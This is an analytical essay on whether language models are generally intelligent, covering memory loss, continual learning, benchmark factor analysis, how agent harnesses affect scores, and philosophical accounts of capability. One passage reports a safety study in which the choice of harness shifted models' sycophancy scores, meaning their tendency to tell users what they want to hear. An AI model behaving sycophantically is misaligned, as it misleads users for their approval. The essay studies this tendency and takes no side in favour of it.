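One medical case suggests that a person can remain intelligent without forming new memories. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards, Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death, could form almost no new conscious memories. But Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. He scored 67 on a memory scale where the average, as with IQ, is 100.

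H.M. could still reason, hold a conversation and understand a new problem. If he was generally intelligent, forgetting between sessions can't be enough to disqualify a machine. A language model can often use information from hours earlier in the same session, whereas H.M. lost new information soon after his attention moved elsewhere.

H.M. kept most of what he had learned in his first 27 years, so his intelligence still depended on a memory that had once worked. A trained model also keeps what it learned before its weights were fixed. H.M.'s dependence on earlier learning is a reason to think that a generally intelligent system must have learned a great deal at some point, but not that it must keep learning.

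A better reply is that H.M. did keep learning in some ways. Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before. Practice was still changing his brain, but it can't change a model with fixed weights. A model with a memory store is almost his opposite, because it has a record of its practice but its underlying ability doesn't improve.

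The IQ figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an IQ test takes an hour or two and mostly measures existing knowledge and reasoning on the spot. It could hardly have detected what H.M. had lost, which is why Scoville and Milner needed a separate memory test. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, he would have lost most of the ten points for memory storage, however well he did on the rest. He also needed other people's care for the rest of his life.

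It seems reasonable to call H.M. generally intelligent in the sense that he could deal with a wide range of problems put in front of him. A system that forgets between sessions can be generally intelligent in this sense too. But ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn every skill that people can learn, and many skills take months of practice. H.M. could not have learned a new profession. A model may already know the profession from its training, but it would have the same difficulty as H.M. in learning a job at a firm whose customs were not in its training data, unless notes from earlier sessions could make up for what it forgot.

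### Can models keep learning?

Research on continual learning aims to remove the problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that used to concentrate on training weights without forgetting and now also studies memory stores, libraries of reusable skills and updates made while a model is in use. Forgetting during training looks partly manageable when developers update a model in bulk. One study in the survey trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on large new bodies of text, and kept the loss of old knowledge close to negligible by mixing in a little of the original training data. Learning one thing at a time, as a person does at work, has proved much harder.

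O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets colder, and trained the model on twenty of them one at a time, starting each round from the weights the previous round had produced. They then asked the model new questions about the first nineteen facts, which required it to apply the facts as well as repeat them.

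The model got only 1% of the questions right after training that repeated each fact in the same two formats, and 46% after training on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The original model got 91% right with the relevant fact in its prompt. That answer set was marked more leniently, so the comparison is rough, but a single line of text in the context was apparently much more dependable than training.

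O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a model retained a fact depended on how they taught it later facts, with no clear effect from how they taught the fact itself. After ten later facts taught through varied examples, the model answered 44% to 48% of the questions about an earlier fact, compared with 8% to 9% when the later training was repetitive. Some forgotten knowledge was evidently still in the weights, though the model could no longer use it to answer questions. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact, but training had made a statement of that fact more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained.

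The experiment taught small models facts that mostly contradicted what they had already learned, which may be harder than ordinary learning. Still, it makes a prediction by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas look optimistic. According to Transformer, he expected someone to solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model could improve itself by editing its own weights. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, suggests that people may come to see the work as a major turning point. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a model with 27 billion parameters studied its failures in mathematics, found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern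 in its weights. Its accuracy then rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen.

This is a lasting change based on the model's own experience, which notes don't provide. But the edit seems to have fixed the model's tendency to leave answers unfinished, and probably didn't teach it any new mathematics. A continual learner would also have to make many such changes over months without losing the earlier ones.

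Google has tried building different speeds of learning into the network itself with a method called Nested Learning. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that some parts of the network change quickly, others slowly, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. A prototype called Hope did better than a standard design on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the article that the results don't solve the problem of forgetting.

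Goodhart also points out a drawback of models that keep learning. People trust today's models partly because their weights don't change, so something that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user. Two copies of it might start out identical and have different abilities a month later, so test results for one would no longer apply to the other.

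## What stays the same when the conditions change?

Most models keep the same weights after release, so a result from one test can still be informative about the next. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well at coding and science questions too. This pattern suggests that something stays stable as conditions vary, but it describes differences between models, and a conclusion about any single model needs further support.

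### A general factor in benchmark scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the idea to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, g for general intelligence, explained this pattern. Researchers now apply his approach to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

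They first calculate how strongly every pair of benchmarks correlates across the models. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If K benchmarks all correlate equally, at r, that sum captures this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Principal component analysis can show how much of the variation in standardized benchmark scores a single component accounts for. The share would be 20% for five unrelated benchmarks and 80% for five that all correlate with one another at 0.75. Some studies instead use factor analysis, which sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark.

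*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50%.

These numbers make the result look tidier than it is. Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but that model failed, and simpler models with one or two factors fit poorly. The model that worked had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and allowances for overlap between three pairs of tests. Also, nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a single large exam, which probably raised the correlations.

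Later studies used more varied benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, included computer use, video and research mathematics, and one factor's share fell to about half. Even so, benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks from the same category do. The median rank correlation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* is 0.73.

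*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, reached a different result. It found three factors in 29 models, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. But its statistical model fit the data poorly, and the three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

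### Why one factor need not mean one ability

The dullest explanation for a general factor is that new models beat old ones at everything. Krakauer tested this with 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. Progress over time therefore accounts for only part of the factor. (Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that claim rests on four models.)

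Epoch AI describes two other possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, so the fact that they rise together doesn't show whether improving one ability would improve the others.

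Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's strengths depend on what its developer chose to work on. The evidence is a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

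Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes them. Godfrey Thomson accepted psychometric g but denied psychological g. In his theory, each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because the tests share some of those abilities. The benchmark data doesn't rule out the same explanation for language models.

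A general factor also can't reflect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of storing new memories. If all models did, those tests would show no differences between models, so they couldn't weaken the factor. A strong general factor can therefore exist even if every model has a serious gap. The gap becomes visible when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for models, so a single scale doesn't fit both.

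These studies also provide little evidence about changing conditions, because they mostly use one score per model on each benchmark. Epoch AI, for instance, keeps only the best score when it has results for the same model at several reasoning settings. Someone has to run several models in several harnesses to find out whether the differences between the models persist when the harness changes.

### Separating the model from the harness

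Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. If three models each take the same test in three harnesses, for example, those sources include the model and the harness.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
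| **Average** | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The squared distances of the nine scores from the overall average of 50 add up to 3,000. The model averages are 30, 50 and 70, and each covers three scores, so differences between models account for

3 × (20² + 0² + 20²) = 2,400

or 80% of the total. The same sum for the harness averages gives 3 × (10² + 0² + 10²) = 600, the remaining 20%. Harness 3 adds 20 points to every model's score compared with Harness 1, and the ranking never changes.

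Suppose Model C scores 50 in Harness 3 instead of 80, perhaps because that harness trims part of the context the model relies on. The total variation is now 2,000. Models account for 1,400 (70%) and harnesses for 200 (10%). The other 400 (20%) is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. Model B now beats Model C in Harness 3, although the share due to models has fallen by only 10 percentage points, so a large share for models doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts the interaction towards a "harness share", which would rise from 20% in the first case to 30% here.

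A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable pass-or-fail result either. If the pass mark is 50, Model B in the original table fails in Harness 1 and passes in the other two, even though it ranks second in all three. Definitions of AGI usually set a threshold, and knowing that one model always beats another doesn't tell us whether either meets it.

### Do rankings survive a new harness?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks for AI agents. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the differences in measured scores that reflects lasting differences. For a ranking of models, the formula is

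reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the variance from some models suiting some tasks, H the variance from some models suiting some harnesses, and E everything else. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. The plain effect of a harness, which raises or lowers every model equally, doesn't appear because it can't change the order.

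Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) but does not change H/h. In the altered example, the standard estimates are M = 200 and H = 100. With unlimited tasks and one harness, the reliability would be 200 / (200 + 100), or 0.67. With three harnesses, it would be 0.86.

Reliability depends heavily on what is being ranked. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks for pairs of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Adding an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same total number of tasks across more benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

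So part of a model's advantage carries over to new harnesses and tasks, but it may barely show up on a single benchmark. Estimates for single benchmarks are also unreliable, because each of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset used only two or three harnesses, and on some, hardly any models ran in more than one. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, just one of 13 models ran in both harnesses.

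METR made a more direct comparison in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compares its own harnesses with the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's ReAct harness is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In its Triframe harness, one copy of the model advises, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have far more elaborate prompts, and each company optimised its product for its own models.

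The commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, made no clear difference to performance. METR resampled its data many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. GPT-5 in Codex did sometimes end a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In METR's preliminary data, Opus 4.5 also seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the effect of a harness may depend on the model.

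Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by only 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. However, tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Other comparisons found far larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites results from a public leaderboard on 50 software problems. When the harness changed from SWE-Agent to a generalist one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Each lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points, much as in the first table above. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the harness didn't affect every model equally.

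These findings are easier to reconcile if competent harnesses give similar results and unsuitable ones lower scores sharply. That would also fit GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the lower-scoring harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. A harness that suits one kind of work may not suit another. METR's plain ReAct loop was competitive on long technical tasks, but in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a harness of the same name was the worst of four for all three models on a customer-service test. The exact gaps in that test are unreliable because each combination of model and harness was run on only 15 tasks.

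### Can the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues expect the harness to account for at least as much variation in performance as the model on long tasks, when comparing leading models of similar ability. In one example, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when run in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the spread between the six models.

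This argument depends largely on the restriction to similar models. If the three models in the first table had averaged 48, 50 and 52 instead of 30, 50 and 70, with the harness effects unchanged, the models' share of the variance would have dropped from 80% to about 4%, but the ranking would still never change. Shares of variance depend on the particular models and harnesses compared, so they can't show which of the two matters more in general.

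The effects of model and harness are closer in size in a comparison that covers a wider mix of models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, which tests whether systems can fix real software bugs. Scores typically varied by 15.6 points when the same model ran in different harnesses, and by 12.0 when the same harness ran different models. Repeat entries of the same pair, submitted at different dates, varied by 5.4. But when the study estimated separate effects for models and harnesses, the models' effects covered a wider range, 47.9 points against 37.6. Teams chose their own combinations rather than being assigned them in an experiment, so a skilled team may have paired a good harness with a good model.

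A small average effect can also hide large effects in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the safety of six models in four setups, one of which was a direct connection with no extra harness. The choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a harness that splits each question among several copies of the model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Safety scores might behave differently from measures of ability, but opposite effects can cancel out in an average of either.

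### People vary too

Ilić and Gignac suggest that models have a stronger general factor than people partly because models don't vary in emotional and physical state as people do. This is only half right, because although a model doesn't get tired, its score depends on what is in its context and on its harness. Testers usually hold these fixed, which makes models look steadier than they are in use.

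People's scores on a good IQ test are fairly steady. When people take the same test twice, a few weeks apart, the two sets of scores typically correlate at about 0.9. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the gap between one person's two scores would have a standard deviation of

15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 6.7 points

Most people also gain a few points from practice. Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled the research in 2010 and found that losing a night's sleep harms simple attention much more than accuracy on reasoning problems. Angela Duckworth and colleagues reported in 2011 that financial incentives raised scores most among people with low initial scores, although later research on healthy adults found that effort made only a small difference.

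Nothing here is close to a fall from 68% to 34%, but IQ and percentage scores aren't directly comparable. IQ measures a person's position relative to other people. If everyone took the test after a sleepless night and the publisher recalculated the averages, most people's IQ would hardly change, however many more questions they got wrong, but their percentage scores would fall.

Personality is a closer parallel, because people's behaviour varies much more than their IQ. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that someone's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to their behaviour in another, with correlations rarely above about 0.3. A child who cheats on a test may be honest about money. Many psychologists took this as a threat to the idea of lasting traits, and the argument over whether the person or the situation matters more went on for decades.

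Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single action is like a single question in an exam. Nobody would expect one question to predict another very well, but the total score can still be reliable. If behaviour on any two days correlates at r, the averages over two separate sets of k days correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, two 14-day averages would correlate at 0.82. Hardy and colleagues' formula works on the same principle, since averaging over more tasks and harnesses reduces the effect of each one's peculiarities.

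Averaging preserved the idea of a stable trait but left out the variation in behaviour. In 2001, William Fleeson accounted for both. He had asked people to report several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they were behaving. A typical person acted in both quite introverted and quite extraverted ways within the same fortnight, yet the overall distribution of their behaviour was very similar from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore proposed that a trait is that distribution. Under this definition, an extravert is someone who acts in outgoing ways more often than most people, so a quiet afternoon is not evidence that a person isn't one.

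Mischel came to think that the variation was part of a person's character. With Yuichi Shoda, he argued in 1995 that people have stable patterns of reacting to particular situations. One child may reliably lash out when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, and another may do the reverse. In generalizability theory, this is a stable interaction between person and situation. Agents show a similar pattern. A model's rank may shift when the harness changes, but Hardy and colleagues could rank particular model-harness pairs very reliably.

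### Where the comparison breaks down

Fleeson's idea applies to models easily, perhaps too easily. While the weights stay fixed, a model's average score on a task under given conditions can't change, so its distribution of scores over any fixed list of conditions is perfectly stable, more so than any person's. This stability follows by definition, whereas showing it in people took weeks of self-reports.

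One reason for the difference is that nobody can reset a person. Someone who takes a second IQ test remembers some of the questions and has had other experiences since the first, so psychologists never test the same person twice in exactly the same state. A tester can start a model from an identical context a thousand times and measure how much of the variation is due to chance, which makes a model's stability much easier to study than a person's.

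A person's abilities persist while the person keeps learning, and what they learn goes with them to a new office. A model with fixed weights, by contrast, is stable partly because it retains nothing from one session to the next. Any notes the system keeps may not be useful to it in a different harness.

The most serious problem is deciding which conditions to include. Fleeson could sample people's behaviour during their ordinary lives, so he got situations in their natural proportions. A model has no comparable ordinary life. It runs in an enormous number of separate sessions, in harnesses that other people built, for purposes that change every month. Zhang and colleagues define the variation due to harnesses as an average over a probability distribution of possible harnesses, but no one knows that distribution. Anyone who reports how a model does "across harnesses" has to choose which ones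 to include, and adding a few bad ones would lower the average without any change to the model.

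## Is general intelligence a property of the model alone?

Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in a jar. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property that an object has all the time but shows only under certain conditions. If a model's abilities are dispositions too, its scores can vary between harnesses while its abilities stay the same.

But a disposition can depend on things outside the object. When people call table salt soluble, they mean that it dissolves in water. About 36 grams dissolve in 100 millilitres of water at room temperature, but hardly any dissolves in cooking oil. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that an object can lose a disposition without changing at all. For example, a key loses the power to open a particular door when somebody changes the lock. So even if general intelligence is a disposition, it could depend as much on a model's surroundings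 as on its weights.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this tradition to language models. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and treat everything else, including the prompt, the harness and the method for sampling tokens, as background conditions. They suggest that most people who test models use a simple idea of capability, in which a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. On this view, just as salt is soluble before anyone wets it, text-davinci-002 could do school arithmetic before anyone discovered that it would do so when prompted with "Let's think step by step".

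Harding and Sharadin think this idea is too permissive. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model replies "57", which is correct, but it is following an order, not adding. They therefore propose a conditional definition: a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. As shorthand, they say the model succeeds when it "tries", without claiming it has intentions.

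To check whether a model's output is an attempt at addition, a tester changes the prompt in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 in "What is 23 + 34?" should change the answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model instructed to output 57 would give the same answer to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding. The tester discards every output that fails either check and calculates how often the rest are correct.

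This explains how a model can keep a capability that nobody sees. Suppose a company runs a model behind a filter that blocks every dangerous reply. The product can't give such replies, but the model can, and would if someone removed the filter. Philosophers say the filter "masks" the ability, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse requests has a similar effect, because it mostly makes the model less likely to try.

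The procedure is flawed for studying stability, though, because it treats an answer that changes with the wording as a failure to try and removes it before calculating the success rate. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 questions right. On 70 of them its answer survives rewording, and 66 of those answers are right. On the other 30 the answer changes, and only 10 are right. Discarding those 30 gives a 94% success rate when the model tries, a figure that by definition excludes its sensitivity to wording. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the result when few outputs remain, and they don't insist on this particular test. But a model that often failed to try would be a poor candidate for general intelligence, so the discarded answers should count against it when general intelligence is being assessed.

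### Knowledge and its expression

Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" may know how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare minds with machines should make the same distinction, because a machine might share a human ability and still behave differently due to superficial limits on how it takes in questions or gives answers.

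Researchers who study infants and animals handle this problem by changing the test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so one project taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, a result that is more credible because the test didn't require him to speak.

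OpenAI made this kind of argument when it complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, and the argument has some merit, since GPT-6 Astra did far better in the harness that kept its reasoning. But Firestone's distinction doesn't settle which limits are superficial. Chomsky treated a small working memory as a limit on performance because it doesn't affect what a speaker knows about grammar. Intelligence tests, however, measure working memory, and it is one of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. A model that loses track of a rule late in a session might therefore be fully competent in logic and still be less intelligent in the ordinary sense. If every failure that depended on conditions counted only as a failure of performance, no evidence could show that competence varies.

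Evaluators can also err in the other direction by holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. People rely on paper, calculators and colleagues, so relying on a harness doesn't by itself set a model apart from them.

### When the prompt does the work

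Both accounts credit a model with more ability than it shows under poor conditions. But good conditions may supply the ability themselves. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a similar problem in 1994. He imagined a dead wire attached to a device that would make it live the instant anyone touched it, so that anyone who did would get a shock. A very helpful prompt might, like Martin's device, create the ability that the test is supposed to detect.

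Something like this happened with Nim. Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied video recordings of it and found that many of Nim's signs followed signs his teachers had just made, so the teachers were supplying part of what looked like Nim's language.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure works well for a prompt that contains the answer, but not for one that contains the method. Suppose the prompt for the seating puzzle lists every step: seat the guests one at a time, check each rule, and go back when a rule fails. Changing a rule would change the model's answer, but rewording wouldn't, so the procedure would count the model as trying to solve the puzzle and, if it usually succeeded, as able to. Dale Schuurmans provided an extreme case in 2023 when he showed that Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model, could simulate a universal computer when given an external memory and a suitable set of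 prompts. It could in principle run any program without any change to its weights. If any prompt and any harness are allowed, that model could already do everything a computer can do, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent.

One way to judge how much a prompt contributes is to count the information in it. "Let's think step by step" has five words. Even if someone had picked each word from a list of 50,000, the phrase would carry only

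5 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 78 bits

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on the 600 problems in MultiArith by 61 points, or 366 problems. If each answer were one of 100 plausible numbers, writing down 366 answers would take about 2,400 bits. The phrase is too short to contain that much information, so the model must have worked out the answers with what was already in its weights. Harding and Sharadin suggest a comparable measure for extra training. If a model learns a task with very little additional computation compared with its original training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

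A short prompt can still contain a valuable idea. Claude Opus 4.6 could play a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game almost perfectly, but only in a harness that supplied a suitable strategy. Whether the harness also supplied the ability depends on whether we mean carrying out a strategy or finding one. Opus 4.6 hadn't found the strategy itself, and ARC Prize wants to measure the ability to find one for an unfamiliar game. The checks can separate these two abilities if the tester changes the game's rules as well as the wording. A model that depends on someone else's strategy will probably keep playing the old way, while one that works out its own will adapt.

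This suggests a limit on how much help a tester can fairly give. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows different conditions for each capability, so a tester could still pick a new harness for every task. To claim generality, a tester needs to show that the system succeeds on most tasks under a single set of conditions. If the tester fixes the prompt and harness first and then chooses unfamiliar tasks, the prompt can't contain the solutions, and the system has to adapt to each task itself.

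### What has the intelligence?

Even when a system is given a fair amount of help, it isn't obvious what should be called generally intelligent. David Chalmers asks a related question about chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) sets out his options. The model is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The machine that runs it serves many users, and one conversation can move between machines. A "virtual instance", a running copy of the model spread across machines over time, survives such moves. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of computing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far.

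Threads are a poor place to locate general intelligence, though they may be what people talk to. Every new session starts a new thread, so if threads had the intelligence, 10,000 simultaneous chats would involve 10,000 separate general intelligences that all happened to have the same abilities. The shared weights explain why the abilities are the same. Chalmers's objection that the weights do nothing until a computer runs them matters less for abilities, because something can have an ability without exercising it, just as salt is soluble even when dry.

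Congdon doubts that threads are well defined. Some versions of GPT-5 send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one. In principle, two companies' models could take turns writing the tokens of a single reply, and he expects the reply would still make sense. If such a pair passed a test of general intelligence that neither model could pass alone, the result would have to be attributed to the combination.

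Another candidate is the character that the model enacts. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as role-playing. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. But if the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. There was no single character with an object in mind, only a range of characters consistent with the conversation. A current model could write "teapot" in its private reasoning before the first question, which would settle the object if the harness retained that reasoning. What the character is thinking can therefore depend on the harness.

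Philosophers also disagree about whether such a character has any lasting existence. Jonathan Birch compares chatbot characters to Frodo Baggins and argues that no persisting entity corresponds to them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* calls this a category error. Whoever is right, characters don't seem to have abilities of their own. A model playing a clumsy beginner at chess will lose games it could have won, but playing Einstein doesn't enable it to produce physics that was otherwise beyond it. When Ku cast GPT-5 as an expert instructor, its LSAT score didn't improve. A character is better understood as another background condition that can hide an ability or bring it out.

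The remaining candidates are the weights and the whole system. Harding and Sharadin's practical rule is to count whatever stays fixed across all the tests as part of the model. They accept that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, and that a complex enough harness in effect makes a new model. By this rule, if a company always ships its model in the same harness, the product is the natural thing to credit with general intelligence, but if people run the same weights in dozens of harnesses, the weights are. The choice isn't purely conventional, though. If general intelligence includes learning a job over several months, fixed weights alone can't have it, and only a system with some form of lasting memory could.

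### Is it all or nothing?

These arguments would matter less if general intelligence were all or nothing, because a system that clearly had it should have it in any reasonable harness. Some people in AI safety think it is all or nothing. They argue that a mind either can or can't invent new concepts and build further ones from them without anyone to correct it. Once it can, they say, there is no known limit to what it could understand, and they cite human science as evidence. Computers offer a precedent, since a machine with a few simple operations and enough memory can run any program, but a slightly simpler machine can't.

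Others accept that there may be a threshold but doubt that crossing it matters much. The skills behind it could improve gradually, so a system just above the threshold would be hardly better than one just below, and existing models may have crossed it already. A third group separates generality from intelligence. They point out that a professor knows more than a child but isn't obviously more general. Even a mouse, which isn't very intelligent, might be general because it can perceive, predict and act in the physical world.

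The precedent from computing supports the all-or-nothing view less well than it seems to. A computer with too little memory can't run every program, and Flan-U-PaLM was universal only with an external store. So even a yes-or-no property as clear as universality belongs to a machine together with its resources. Flan-U-PaLM also shows that a system can be universal without being intelligent.

The measurements seem to fit an ability that comes in degrees better than one that is all or nothing. In the Standard harness, Astra's score on unfamiliar games varied widely with its effort setting. Astra could still have had an all-or-nothing ability throughout and used it more effectively at some settings than at others. But then knowing that a system has the ability would help us very little in predicting what it will do.

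### AGI relative to a set of tasks

A definition can also turn a graded quantity into a yes-or-no answer by setting a pass mark. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, does this formally, and argues that there is no such thing as AGI in absolute terms. An agent A can count as AGI only relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives the probability of each task, a performance measure Π, and a budget B for computation, memory, time, practice and tools:

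AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

The agent has to satisfy nine axioms. They cover breadth, adapting to new tasks, transferring what it has learned, combining tasks, robustness, autonomy, using tools, judging its own chances of success, and keeping within constraints. The breadth axiom is

P( Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ, with τ drawn from μ

The agent must reach the score θ on a randomly drawn task τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 5%, it may fail on at most one task in 20, where common tasks count for more than rare ones.

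This notation covers most of the conditions that Morris and colleagues left open. The agent can carry a memory that changes as it works, so its trained weights are only its starting state. A paraphrase counts as a small change to the task, and tool calls count against the budget. One axiom requires tools to raise the agent's average score by a set amount, which oddly means that a system that already scored full marks without tools couldn't be AGI.

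Majumdar's relativity theorem holds that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof picks one task that the agent does well and one that it does worse. It then takes a distribution that contains only the good task and another that contains only the bad one, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. (It passes over the axioms on transfer and tool use, which require an improvement in the score and not just a high score.)

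The argument works for the breadth axiom, but a task distribution μ with only one task has very little to do with generality. A chess program satisfies the axiom if μ contains only chess. So the theorem mainly shows that the definition needs some restriction on μ. People who disagree about AGI usually have in mind broad ranges of human work that overlap a great deal, and the proof doesn't show that an agent's status would change between those ranges.

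### How small a change can undo it?

Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can take it away. The proof starts from any task on which the agent scores below θ. Call it τ_bad, and mix some of it into the original distribution:

μ′ = (1 − η) × μ + η × (τ_bad every time)

If η is 6%, for example, the new distribution draws τ_bad 6% of the time and otherwise draws from μ. Majumdar measures the size of a change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. Here that distance is at most η. The agent now fails at least η of the time, so the breadth axiom no longer holds if η is greater than δ.

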